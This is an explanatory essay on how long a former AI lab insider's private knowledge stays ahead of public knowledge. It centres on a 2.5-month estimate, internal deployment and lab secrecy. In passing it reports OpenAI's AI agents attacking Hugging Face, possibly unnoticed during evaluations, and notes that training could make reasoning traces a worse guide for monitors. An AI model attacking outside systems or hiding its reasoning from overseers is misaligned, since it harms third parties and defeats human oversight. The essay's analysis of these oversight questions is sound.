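# How long a former AI researcher's inside knowledge stays ahead of public knowledge

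## What people inside an AI company know, and how it goes out of date

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and are known as frontier AI companies, or labs. Their staff see unpublished models, plans and test results, and when staff leave, journalists and legislators often ask them how soon AI will match human abilities. In September 2024, a United States Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives". One witness, Saunders (2024), said in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* that he had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff. He also gave the company's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI): "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

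Suppose a researcher resigns from a frontier AI company and says in an interview a year later that she expects AGI by 2030. She is a former insider, someone who had access to non-public information at such a company and has left. Part of her forecast will rest on papers, benchmark scores and arguments that anyone can look up. The rest comes from what she saw at work, and a year is long enough for much of that to have become public or stopped being true.

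### From training to release

How far ahead of public knowledge a researcher is on her last day depends partly on how companies build models. They begin with pretraining, in which a model learns patterns from a very large body of data, mostly by predicting what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says this stage often takes the most computing power. The result is a "base model". In post-training, the company trains it further on selected examples and feedback so that it follows instructions and does particular tasks well. The company then tests the model, adds an interface and filters, and releases it.

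According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in AI since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from model size alone. A researcher who left just after a pretraining run ended may therefore never have seen what the model could do after months of post-training.

Staff inside a company also get access to a new model gradually. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary, quotes Anthropic's account of how it gave staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional use during late-stage training, and more and more of them adopted the model. This is internal deployment, a company's use of a model for its own work. The company may later release the model to the public or keep it internal permanently. Pistillo counts six months of internal availability for GPT-4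 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. Buck, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, counts about seven months from the end of pretraining. The two figures are compatible because they count from different events.

Two intervals are easy to confuse. The *internal lead* is the time between a capability existing inside a company and the public being able to use it. The *disclosure lag* is the time between people inside a company knowing something and outsiders learning of it, whether or not they can use it. Buck notes that Anthropic published evaluation results for its Mythos model about a month after deploying it internally, and had no plans to release it at the time. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026)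 adds that those results included a large jump in cyber capabilities. The disclosure lag was therefore short, but the internal lead continued because the public still couldn't use the model.

By contrast, anyone could pay to use GPT-4 in 2023, but OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of its size, architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method. For someone who wants to forecast AGI, the disclosure lag probably matters more than the delay before a model's release, though people learn things from a month of using a model that they can't learn from a table of scores.

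### The kinds of inside knowledge

When most people think of inside knowledge, they mean knowing about models before they are released. Buck would have liked to know before GPT-4's release that it was qualitatively more intelligent than one might have expected. By his count, OpenAI also spent ten months keeping secret the work behind o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering.

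Insiders can even know something about a model that does not exist yet. For GPT-4, OpenAI trained much smaller models by the same methods, with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and fitted a curve to their results:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computing power spent on training, and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The constant c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and a and b come from the fit. Shortly after the big run started, the team used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss, and the prediction was accurate. The team also made a similar forecast of the share of programming problems GPT-4 would solve, which held up well on most of the problems. An employee who saw those curves knew something about GPT-4 before it had finished training. But knowing a model's loss is far from knowing what it can do, and OpenAI conceded that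 some capabilities remained hard to predict. For example, models had been getting worse at one test as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Insiders also know about training methods and the results of experiments. The usual example is the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. According to Buck, people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew them before DeepMind published them. Insiders also know about failed or disappointing experiments, which companies have little reason to publish. Buck thinks OpenAI staff learned well before outsiders that simply scaling up reinforcement learning (training by reward) on long, multi-step tasks would not bring massive gains. Knowing that would have helped a forecaster a lot. A less definite kind of technical knowledge is which ideas a lab is trying. One reader points out in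 a comment under Buck's post that people inside a lab work on an idea for years before the lab knows it will succeed. Some of those ideas never work, as the reader admits, but it is still informative to know what serious people are trying.

Buck himself rates a different part of the technical knowledge highest: how companies train models to behave well, which problems turn up, and what they do about them. His main example is "character training", which shapes a model's personality and values. He says the public knows very little about how it is done in practice. Another reader disagreed, saying the subject is already fairly open and citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's writing on it. Most of this knowledge concerns how safe the models are and bears only indirectly on when AGI will arrive.

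Then there are plans, computing resources and release dates. An engineer who joined OpenAI in May 2024 and left about a year later describes one such plan in *Reflections on OpenAI*. In November 2024 the company had set itself the goal of launching a coding agent during 2025. By February a few internal tools were in circulation, and the team then built the product, Codex, in seven weeks. Someone who resigned that December would have known that a coding agent was coming and could not have known what it would look like. Charnock and colleagues list further things that they think companies ought to disclose, and their list doubles as an inventory of what outsiders mostly lack:

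- the share of computing for in-house AI work that goes to internally deployed models;
- how long those models run without human steering;
- what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews.

They also count early knowledge of a new pretraining run as sensitive business information. Some plans are public, though. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

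Insiders may also know of safety incidents and near misses. The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years* quotes Saunders on long periods when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen OpenAI's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Outsiders had no way to find this out. But working at a company doesn't guarantee knowing about its incidents. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), they thought OpenAI may have shut down the agents' evaluations without realising what the agents were doing.

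Insiders also know how the organisation and its leaders behave, much of which is not secret. It would be useful to know how a company's managers react to evidence that a model is misbehaving, but Buck observes that this is hard to judge from outside even though nobody is hiding it. Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, drew on two and a half years on OpenAI's board to tell the Senate how fragile internal guardrails are when money is at stake. She said some companies fit their safety work to the launch date, when they ought to launch only once they have met a safety standard. Knowledge of how one company behaves transfers poorly to another.

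Finally, people learn a skill by doing the work. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, an engineer says he joined partly to build an intuition for how companies train models and where capabilities were heading. He learned that most ideas start as small experiments, that the promising ones go into a bigger run, and that a big run mostly involves debugging unexpected problems. A reader of Buck's post adds that someone who only reads a lab's internal documents gains less than someone who can run experiments and learn from the results.

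### Three ways of losing value

Publication is the plainest way for a former researcher's knowledge to lose its advantage, because everyone else can then know it too, even though it is still accurate. The Chinchilla results gave an advantage to those who had them until DeepMind published them, and a leak or an independent rediscovery would also have ended that advantage.

A former researcher's knowledge can also go out of date while it is still secret. Suppose an engineer learned GPT-4's exact size and training compute in 2023, and nobody ever leaked the figures. In 2026 they would still be secret, but she could infer almost nothing from them about when AGI will arrive, because companies have since trained several generations of better models, partly by methods that GPT-4 did not use. How long companies keep a fact secret is therefore a poor measure of how long a leaver's advantage lasts.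 It gives at most an upper limit for that piece of knowledge.

Knowledge of plans ages worse, because a plan can change and leave anyone who remembers it with a false belief. *Reflections on OpenAI* says the company "changes direction on a dime". When the engineer arrived and asked about the next quarter's roadmap, he heard that there wasn't one, though the company did have one by the time he left. This is one man's view of one company, but he means it as praise and has no obvious reason to exaggerate. A researcher who left with a release schedule in her head may have no way of learning that her old colleagues have dropped it. If she keeps relying on it, she is worse off than an outsider who is aware that he doesn't know the company's plans.

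Different kinds of inside knowledge go out of date in different ways. Test scores for an unreleased model lose most of their value when the company releases the model or a better one replaces it. Knowledge of a failed experiment may stay private for years, then go out of date when somebody makes the same idea work with ten times the compute.

An insider's judgement of an organisation can go out of date as its people and their roles change, even though there is no set date when it becomes public. OpenAI grew from a little over 1,000 employees to more than 3,000 during the engineer's year there, which put him in the top 30% by length of service. He writes that nearly everyone in the leadership was doing a drastically different job from two or three years before. Skill looks like the most durable kind of inside knowledge, because no announcement can make it public and it goes out of date only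 as fast as the methods change.

### Who knows what

No employee knows everything that the company knows. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* relays a Financial Times report on "information tenting" at OpenAI, which gives staff access only to projects they are specifically cleared for. While OpenAI was developing o1, code-named Strawberry, the people working on it could discuss it only with colleagues who had clearance. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the newspaper, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. OpenAI has since refined the rules. Some OpenAI staff may therefore have learned what o1 could do only shortly before the public did.

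The engineer's account is consistent with this. He describes Slack workspaces with different permissions and tighter restrictions on revenue and spending figures, and he regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company announced it to staff. Access probably depends on rank as well. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, predicts that labs will reserve key information for senior researchers and restrict access further as the stakes rise, but it does not report what labs do now.

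Buck estimates that the whole advantage of working inside a lab is about two and a half months of foresight. He still guesses that a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between an outside researcher and the chief executive. The outsider he has in mind is someone like himself, who talks to lab staff all the time.

An employee also sees only her own company from the inside. If a competitor gets an important result, she has to wait for it to become public or hear about it through gossip, which is fairly common. Buck often learns about one lab from friends at another, and a commenter on his post has the impression that secrets spread much more readily between labs than from labs to the public. A former employee who keeps her friends at the labs may still hear some of this gossip.

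Rumours give insiders an incomplete picture, however. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the reinforcement learning behind its reasoning models. He also says that V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was much better than most people, including employees of American labs, had expected. Insiders can even be at a disadvantage, because those who believe that they and their colleagues hold the secret to some capability may ignore outside research on it.

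### The ordinary outside view

If everything the researcher saw has by now become public, gone out of date or changed, her forecast deserves the same treatment as any other careful person's. Under this *ordinary outside view*, readers judge a forecast on public evidence, its reasoning and the forecaster's track record, and give no extra weight to private information. Her years at the lab can still count in her favor. If they made her a better judge of which research directions are promising, this should show in her arguments and in how her earlier predictions turned out.

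A former insider's predicted date for AGI may owe more to her colleagues' shared conviction than to anything confidential. Toner told the Senate that many people inside the labs saw AGI as achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three, while policy circles tended to treat it as science fiction or marketing. But the main reason she gave for the insiders' confidence was a steady trend over more than ten years of AI progress, which outsiders can also plot. The colleagues' conviction could itself be weak evidence if some of them had seen more than the former insider had, but it is hard to tell from the outside whether they had.

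In the study of forecasting, "outside view" has an older meaning: predicting from how similar cases turned out. For example, you can estimate how long a kitchen renovation will take by asking how long other people's took, instead of adding up the steps of your own. Applied to AGI, this might mean checking how often earlier predictions of human-level AI came true on time. This older meaning describes a forecasting method, whereas the ordinary outside view concerns which information makes a forecaster more credible. A current employee with full access can still reason from past cases, and an outsider can build a detailed step-by-step model from public data. Someone who takes the ordinary outside view of the researcher's 2030 date can therefore test that date by either method.

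## The case that the advantage lasts only a few months

Buck Shlegeris's position is roughly that a former insider doesn't stay ahead for long because she had little private knowledge to begin with. He drafted the 2026 Redwood Research post behind many of the examples above, with substantial edits from Anders. Its estimate that a lab employee's information is worth about 2.5 months of foresight appears to be the only published figure of its kind.

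### A job or a crystal ball

The estimate comes from a thought experiment in which Buck chooses between a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with all the private information that normally comes with it, and a crystal ball that tells him everything he would otherwise know n months from now. He judges both options by how much they would teach him that helps make AI go well. He would presumably take the job if the ball showed him only a day ahead, and the ball if it showed him ten years ahead. He estimates that he would be indifferent between them at 2.5 months.

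The ball would show Buck more than published papers, because he counts all "semi-public" information about AI, including rumours that reach him. It would also show him things that nobody at any company knows yet, such as the result of an experiment a lab will start next month. An employee doesn't know those things, but she knows things about her own company that may never become public. The two options therefore overlap only partly, and Buck is saying that they are about equally useful to him.

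He calls the figure his median guess and says he isn't very sure of it. He says the median view among the company staff he has asked is similar, but he doesn't say how many people he asked or where they worked. He would like somebody to do a proper survey, which nobody appears to have done.

The staff's agreement is some evidence, because they have seen the private information and Buck mostly hasn't. He has to judge from past secrets he later learned about, which excludes any that are still secret. He partly acknowledges this when he writes that little information "(as far as we know)" was common knowledge across the labs without being public. On the other hand, staff who answer such a question from an AI safety researcher may already be unusually open with him, and would then see a smaller gap between what they know and what he knows.

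### Where an employee knows more

Buck reaches his total by looking at safety work, model capabilities and algorithms separately. He ranks them by importance but doesn't give a number of months for each.

He ranks knowledge of safety work as the most valuable thing that employees learn. It includes how companies train models to behave well, prevent misuse, and combine safety training with the reinforcement learning that makes models more capable. Some employees he knows have moderately changed their minds about the risk of misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) after seeing how their company trains its models. Others told him that the private information hadn't changed their views much. If this is the most valuable thing that employees learn, and it changes some of their views moderately and others' hardly at all, a total advantage of a few months is believable.

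One commenter on Buck's post found it odd that companies would guard this knowledge closely, because alignment techniques seem less commercially sensitive than methods for making models more capable, and the moral case for publishing them is stronger. Another reader said that character training is already fairly open. If that is right, the largest part of the employee's advantage is smaller than Buck thinks, and his total should be lower.

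The second kind of inside knowledge is about model capabilities. Buck seldom gets private information of this kind, and he gives GPT-4 and o1 as examples of when it would have helped. But he thinks companies now release most models fairly soon after training and testing them, so employees don't learn what the models can do much earlier than anyone else.

Employees can also misjudge a model they have access to. Buck writes that ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who had worked on it and Buck himself, who had already talked to chatbots built on language models. The builders had all the technical facts about ChatGPT and still didn't foresee how the public would react. In the case of DeepSeek V3, the staff of American labs underestimated a model that another company had built. Both cases suggest that seeing a lab's models early helps less with forecasting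 than one would expect, though neither shows that employees know less than outsiders.

Buck ranks algorithms and model architecture last because he doubts that the companies have many important technical secrets, and he thinks most of the secrets they do have make little difference to safety. He thinks none of the publicly known changes in architecture since GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, matters for understanding alignment, though some matter a little for forecasting the economics of AI. He makes an exception for how companies train reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Safety researchers read this chain of thought for signs of trouble. Buck would like to know how much training on the final answer also changes the chain of thought, since that could make it a worse guide to what the model is doing.

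### How much the open models prove

His evidence that the labs have few technical secrets is that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, aren't far behind the best closed ones. The developers of open models have less computing power and worse data. If the closed labs also had much better secret methods, the open models would probably be far behind.

Even before Buck's post, at least one insider thought the labs had little to hide. *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023) published a leaked memo in which a Google researcher argued that neither company had a lasting advantage and that open-source AI would outcompete both. Patel and Ahmad disagreed with the memo, as did other researchers they asked. Open models have since stayed fairly close to the closed ones without overtaking them, which fits Buck's modest claim better than the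 memo's bolder one.

Buck notes in a footnote, however, that developers of open-weight models probably rely heavily on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer can copy much of a model's ability this way without learning how the original company produced it. The gap in performance may therefore be small even if open-weight developers are far behind on methods, which are what an employee would know about.

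Two commenters under the post question this argument. One has the impression that labs have kept many trade secrets from the wider research community, and can't see how this fits with open models being so close. The commenter offers three possible explanations, of which only the last really supports Buck's argument: distillation may account for more of the open models' progress than Buck implies, the open models may be worse than they look, or the secrets may not matter much.

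The other commenter calls the claim about open models "basically false". The commenter says that open developers concentrate on coding and agentic tasks (jobs a model carries out over many steps), so they are further behind elsewhere, and that they have less reason to keep test questions out of their training data, which inflates their scores. The commenter admits that the point about scores rests partly on a paper from three or four years ago. Still, *How far behind are open models* is consistent with it, finding a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

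This commenter nevertheless agrees with Buck that the labs have few important secrets, and thinks their lead comes mainly from computing power. That supports the short estimate better than the argument from open models does, because a researcher can't take computing power with her when she resigns. Neither commenter proposes a number to replace 2.5 months, so they cast doubt on one of Buck's reasons without showing that the true figure is higher.

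### The pressure to release

Much of the case for a short advantage depends on competition. Buck thinks OpenAI's lead has shrunk so much since ChatGPT that holding back a leading model for seven months, as it did with GPT-4, would probably be too risky. A company that delays can lose customers to a rival whose model is nearly as good, so it releases early, and outsiders soon see what its staff have seen.

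The policy analyst Dean W. Ball, quoted on Willison's blog (2026), argues that a company has only a few months after release in which its model is still at the frontier. After that, competitors catch up and profit margins fall, so every week of delay uses up part of a short earning period. Ball was objecting to the prospect of the US government limiting which companies may use the newest models. His argument explains why a lab would want to release quickly, but the example also shows that the lab doesn't always get to decide.

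The Information reported that Sam Altman, under pressure from Google's Gemini 3 model, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT and told OpenAI colleagues that a new reasoning model was nearly ready to launch. The same report described a second model, code-named Garlic, which OpenAI's chief research officer had mentioned to some colleagues only the week before. An employee who resigned after hearing about Garlic would have known of it only about a week before the public did, though she might have known more about it than the report disclosed.

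Competitors also copy one another's methods. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, said in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that OpenAI had worked on reasoning for years, and that reasoning then spread to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in a few months. Supporters of the short estimate can point to that quick spread, but a researcher who left while the work was still secret could have stayed ahead of the public for much longer, because her lead would include the time before the spread began.

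McGrew's second example better supports the view that the advantage lasts only a few months. While OpenAI was training o1, the team already knew it wanted a reasoning model to use tools, such as a search engine, in the middle of its reasoning. It took another six months to build this and release it in o3. Someone who left during that time would have known the plan, but McGrew calls the idea "pretty obvious", and a thoughtful outsider could have guessed it.

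Some people doubt that competition will keep forcing quick releases. Interconnects' *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* predicts that labs will wait longer before making their best models available to outside developers, to save scarce computing capacity and prevent distillation. One participant in a discussion under *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* argues that companies may not want to release their best models, partly because they will benefit less from gaining users. Buck himself thinks the pressure would ease if one company got well ahead of the rest.

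Even strong competition pushes companies to release models much more than to disclose their methods. A company earns money by selling access to a model and gains nothing commercially by telling rivals how it trained the model. Competition may even make companies more secretive about methods. It therefore shortens the advantage mostly in Buck's second area, capabilities, and does little to shorten it in safety practices, which he considers more important.

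### What the 2.5 months measures

Buck compares a current employee with himself, an unusually well-informed outsider who occasionally hears what sounds like an important company secret. A senator or a newspaper reader hears none of this and starts further behind, though nobody seems to have estimated how far. This gap matters less when the senator is deciding how much weight to give a former employee's forecast, because the senator could also consult an outsider like Buck. The senator should then compare the former employee with the best-informed outsider they can reach.

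The 2.5-month estimate also measures how useful inside knowledge is for making AI go well, which differs from how useful it is for forecasting AGI. The details of character training, which make up much of what Buck values most, would matter very little to a forecaster. Algorithms would matter more, as the examples of Chinchilla and the disappointing results with reinforcement learning suggest. An estimate made for forecasting AGI dates could be higher or lower than 2.5 months, and the post gives no good way to tell which.

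Buck considers only the information an insider gets from the job. *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, a career guide, lists some of the other benefits: stronger models, more computing power, better infrastructure for experiments and stronger collaborators. Buck is mostly right to leave these out for a former insider, since she loses access to them when she leaves. But she keeps whatever skill she gained from using them, which the 2.5-month figure doesn't include.

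Being 2.5 months behind also puts an outsider at a greater disadvantage when progress speeds up, because more happens in that time. The estimate is also specific to 2026. Buck suspects that the labs now have fewer secrets as important as Chinchilla or the early work on reasoning, which is one reason he gives for his low number. He would presumably have given a higher number for someone who left OpenAI in early 2024, while the work behind o1 was still secret.

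### From size to lifetime

A researcher who leaves with a 2.5-month advantage doesn't necessarily lose it 2.5 months later. It's true that if everything she knows on her last day becomes public within n months, then n months after she leaves, an outsider who has kept up with the news knows all of it, and her old knowledge no longer puts her ahead. But n in this argument is the time her last secret takes to come out. Buck's n measures how much her secrets are worth, which can be very different.

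Suppose, for illustration, that useful public news arrives at 10 points a month, so 2.5 months of it is worth 25 points. By Buck's estimate, the researcher's private knowledge is also worth 25 points on the day she leaves. If none of it has come out 2.5 months later, the outsider will have gained 25 points from the news and will know as much as she did on her last day, but she will have read the same news and will still be 25 points ahead. If facts worth 20 of her points have come out by then, she will be 5 points ahead, and will stay there until the remaining facts leak or go out of date.

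Taken literally, the thought experiment even implies that some of her knowledge stays private for longer than 2.5 months. If all of it came out within that time, the crystal ball would show Buck everything the job could teach him, plus news from every other company, so he should prefer the ball. He says he would have no preference, so he must think the employee knows some useful things that take longer to come out. This inference shouldn't be given much weight, because the figure is a rough guess and he wasn't writing about people who leave. Still, his number can't be used as an upper limit on how long a former insider stays ahead.

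Some facts never become public, so an insider's advantage on them never expires. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that, with very light federal regulation, AI companies themselves decide when to report worrying behaviour in their models. A researcher who saw such behaviour before her company quietly retrained the model may know something outsiders will never learn. The same goes for many failed experiments.

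For the advantage to last only a few months, whatever stays secret must also soon stop mattering. Buck gives some support for this in the case of technical knowledge, since the three algorithmic secrets he thinks mattered for safety are now mostly public and he doesn't expect many more like them. He gives much less support in the case of safety practices, because in his view so little about character training is public. A few months is therefore easier to believe when a former insider is predicting the date of AGI than when she is describing how her old company handles a misbehaving model.

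## The case that some of it lasts for years, or is growing

Nobody appears to have published a competing figure, measured in years, to Buck's 2.5 months. The evidence that a former insider stays ahead for longer comes from comments under his post, accounts by people who have worked at the labs, and interviews with researchers. Much of it concerns things a company doesn't reveal when it releases a model, such as the ideas its researchers are pursuing and how its managers behave. The rest is about the future, when companies may release less than they do now.

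### Ideas that take years to work

A commenter on Buck's post wrote that people inside a lab work on ideas for years before knowing whether the ideas will succeed. If that is right, a researcher who resigns today has heard of some of the ideas behind the models of 2028 or 2029, and the models released before then may not reveal them.

OpenAI's years of work on reasoning, which Bob McGrew has described, are a good example. Buck dates an early version, known as Q*, to November 2023 at the latest. An employee who left at the start of 2023 may have known, more than a year and a half before the public could use o1, that OpenAI took the idea seriously.

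The commenter doesn't mention an employer, so we can't tell whether they are reporting what they saw in a lab or guessing from outside. But Calvin French-Owen, the former OpenAI engineer who wrote *Reflections on OpenAI*, describes something similar. When he left in 2025, he knew of a handful of areas where OpenAI wanted to compete but hadn't yet announced its plans.

The same commenter's impression that labs have kept many trade secrets is easier to reconcile with strong open-weight models if distillation explains much of their strength. Toner (2026) told the Senate there is strong evidence that Chinese AI companies use distillation to extract capabilities from American models, though she called it far from the only factor. Because distillation copies a model's abilities and not the methods used to build it, those methods could stay secret for years while open models keep up.

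Some safety research may never be published. Tan (2026), in *Labs' unpublishable alignment science*, suspects that labs have an "internal warehouse" of alignment work that they can't publish because it is too close to their post-training secrets. He is guessing, but this would explain why companies guard alignment techniques that seem to have little commercial value, which a reader asked Buck about.

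The main objection is that many of the ideas will fail, and a researcher who leaves early doesn't find out which. The commenter concedes that labs will also neglect some things that turn out to be important. French-Owen writes that it's often unclear in advance which ideas will be most fruitful. He recalls that OpenAI had three or four prototypes of Codex, its coding agent, before it decided to push for a launch. Someone who resigned at that stage could have seen every prototype without knowing what OpenAI would release.

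To forecast AGI, however, she may only need to know the chance that at least one idea will work. Suppose her lab is pursuing ten promising ideas, each with an independent 10% chance of succeeding within three years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. An outsider who assumes the lab has only five such ideas would put the chance at 41%, so knowing the number of ideas helps.

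But suppose the true chance of success is 5% for each idea, and she believes it is 10% because her colleagues were enthusiastic. Ten ideas then give a 40% chance of at least one success. Her forecast of 65% is far too high, while the outsider's is almost exactly right, even though he was wrong about both numbers. To do better than him, she needs to know how often such ideas succeed, and many of the results she would learn this from arrive after she has left. Her knowledge of research directions may stay private for years, but on its own it does little to improve her estimate of when AGI will arrive.

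### What people learn by doing

Some of what a researcher knows would be hard to pass on even if her company allowed it. The commenter who ranked running experiments above reading a lab's documents borrowed a distinction from reinforcement learning. A system that learns "on policy" learns from the results of its own actions, while one that learns "off policy" learns from a record of what another system did. Someone who only reads the documents is learning off policy, though questioning the people who ran the experiments also helps.

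In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei makes the same comparison and gives examples from his own research. He made a series of decisions on instinct while working on deep research, an AI agent that searches the web and writes reports. He later spent a month revisiting them with ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system to see what it contributes. He says the ablations taught him unique lessons about what type of reinforcement learning works well. A colleague who read only a description of the finished system would probably have missed those lessons.

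Staff may also learn from watching several generations of models arrive. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and found that those at frontier companies took the prospect of very fast progress more seriously than academics did. A scientist who had left a frontier company thought the difference came largely from first-hand experience. People in the labs remember what AI was like two and four years earlier, and which objections later proved wrong.

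A researcher keeps such memories after she resigns, but it is less clear that they make her forecasts more accurate. Some lab researchers pointed out that "deep believers" are more likely to join a frontier company, and more sceptical participants said that labs have a reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. Outsiders can also look up what older models could do, even if they didn't see it at the time.

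There is some evidence that employers gain from the experience workers bring with them. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used about 535 million employment records to trace how AI workers moved between firms from 2010 to 2022, and measured how central each firm was in this network. When a firm's centrality rose by one standard deviation, its value the next year was about 2.3% higher, controlling for its assets, cash and workforce size.

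One explanation is that recruits bring useful know-how from their old employers. Another is that investors favour firms that are good at attracting AI staff. The study doesn't measure knowledge directly, so it can't show which is right. Its network also includes banks, carmakers and retailers, and its data end before OpenAI released GPT-4. Even if recruits do bring useful know-how, knowledge that helps their next employer build a better product won't necessarily help anyone predict AGI.

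Skill also goes out of date, but more slowly than knowledge. Wei's lessons are about the kind of reinforcement learning that labs were using at the time. If labs move to other methods, those lessons will matter less, though he will presumably still be good at designing ablations.

### Knowing the people

A former researcher may have seen how her lab's leaders react when a test goes badly or a competitor gets ahead. The public doesn't learn this from a model release, so she would keep this advantage however quickly the lab released its models. People's characters also change slowly, so if she watched an executive overrule the safety team in 2024, she might reasonably expect him to do it again in 2027.

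French-Owen's account shows how an insider can correct what the public believes about a company. He writes that more people at OpenAI were working on safety than you would guess from reading its critics. They concentrated on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons, and he saw less work on theoretical ones such as AI systems seeking power. OpenAI hadn't published most of this work, so outsiders would have struggled to find out how it was divided.

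His account is also the best evidence that such knowledge goes out of date quickly. Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos* reports that he joined OpenAI in May 2024 and left in June 2025. It repeats his statements that the company grew from about 1,000 to 3,000 staff and that he was in the top 30% by length of service, but gives no independent count.

His figures are consistent with each other. By his count, OpenAI grew from 1,000 to 3,000 staff in his first year, so the original 1,000 would have made up a third of the staff if they had all stayed. Being in the top 30% by tenure implies that about 900 people had been there as long as he had, and so about 100 of the original staff had left. His numbers are too round for that estimate of departures to mean much, but they do imply that about 70% of the staff had arrived after him. A researcher who resigned in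 the month he joined would not have worked with most of the people at the company a year later.

French-Owen thinks most of the leaders who left did so because their jobs had changed drastically. OpenAI was also hiring many senior people from outside, and the culture may have changed as they arrived. He writes that people who had been there longest were more likely to see the company as a research lab or as a non-profit working for good. Someone who left in 2021 might therefore describe an organisation that recent recruits wouldn't recognise.

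Still, a company can triple in size while the same few people decide whether to delay a release. Sam Altman was running OpenAI before French-Owen arrived and after he left. French-Owen is also describing only one company in a year of unusual growth. His account gives strong reason to doubt a former insider's description of how teams work or who checks what, but much less reason to doubt her description of a chief executive who is still in the job. Her knowledge of that executive could stay useful for years, though mostly for predicting how his company will handle a dangerous model, and less for predicting when anyone will be able to build AGI.

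### If companies release less

Buck thinks this small advantage will shrink in the near term as competition speeds up releases. It may then become much larger near an "intelligence explosion", a rapid, self-reinforcing process in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

If a company sells a model that speeds up AI research, competitors can use it to catch up. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), companies may become more reluctant to release such models, which would widen the gap between the AI they use themselves and the AI the public can use. Buck adds that he might stop hearing the gossip he relies on.

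Outsiders would have few ways to learn about a system that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that users, researchers, journalists and competitors all produce information about a released system, but not about one that only the company's staff use. It also notes that an internal system needs stable versions less, because no customers depend on it. The company can keep retraining it and connecting it to other systems without a launch that would alert outsiders.

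In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each, and asked them whether companies would release models that could significantly speed up AI research. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five came from other companies or non-profits.

Of the twenty participants who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep the models internal and four expected public release. The other six gave more qualified answers. For example, some thought it would vary between companies, or that a company might sell a weaker version and keep the full one for itself.

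The most common reason for expecting secrecy, which came up in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. In ten interviews, people pointed to the shortage of computing power, since a company can't use the same chips for customers and for its own research. One former frontier company scientist suggested that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. People also cited the need for money, in ten interviews, as a reason against expecting secrecy. A start-up founder thought people overrated the chance of secrecy, because labs must raise billions of dollars every year and show investors growing revenue.

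The abstract gives a higher figure, saying that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for internal use. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The lower figure is safer because it leaves out people with no clear view and counts qualified answers separately.

These are opinions about a hypothetical case from a small group. The researchers invited 182 people, and only 25 agreed. Ten came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations, and the researchers acknowledge that the sample wasn't random. They used Claude, Anthropic's model, to classify the answers and didn't measure how consistently different people would have classified them. The interviews are more useful for the reasons participants gave than for the percentages.

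The study also used a broad definition, covering any AI system that can "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models", which arguably already includes coding agents. Anthropic and OpenAI both use their own coding agents internally and sell them to the public, so a model that helps with research doesn't automatically stay secret. Companies would probably have to gain much more from keeping a model to themselves before they gave up the revenue from selling it.

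### More progress in each month

Suppose that companies do start to hold back models that greatly speed up their research. A current employee would then have a larger advantage for two reasons: the public would have to wait longer for each model, and more would happen during the wait. If a lab makes progress at speed v and its internal models are L months ahead of public ones, her advantage is roughly

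A = v × L

When a lab is three months ahead of the public, a researcher who leaves has seen three months' worth of progress that the public hasn't. If AI triples the lab's speed and the lab keeps its models internal for six months, the same researcher is ahead by 18 months' worth of progress at the old speed. The numbers are invented, but they show how modest increases in secrecy and speed can together make a large difference.

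If she resigns, the higher speed makes her fall behind her former colleagues faster. After t months, she is v × t behind them. With progress three times as fast as before, the models she remembers would be as out of date after six months as they would previously have been after 18.

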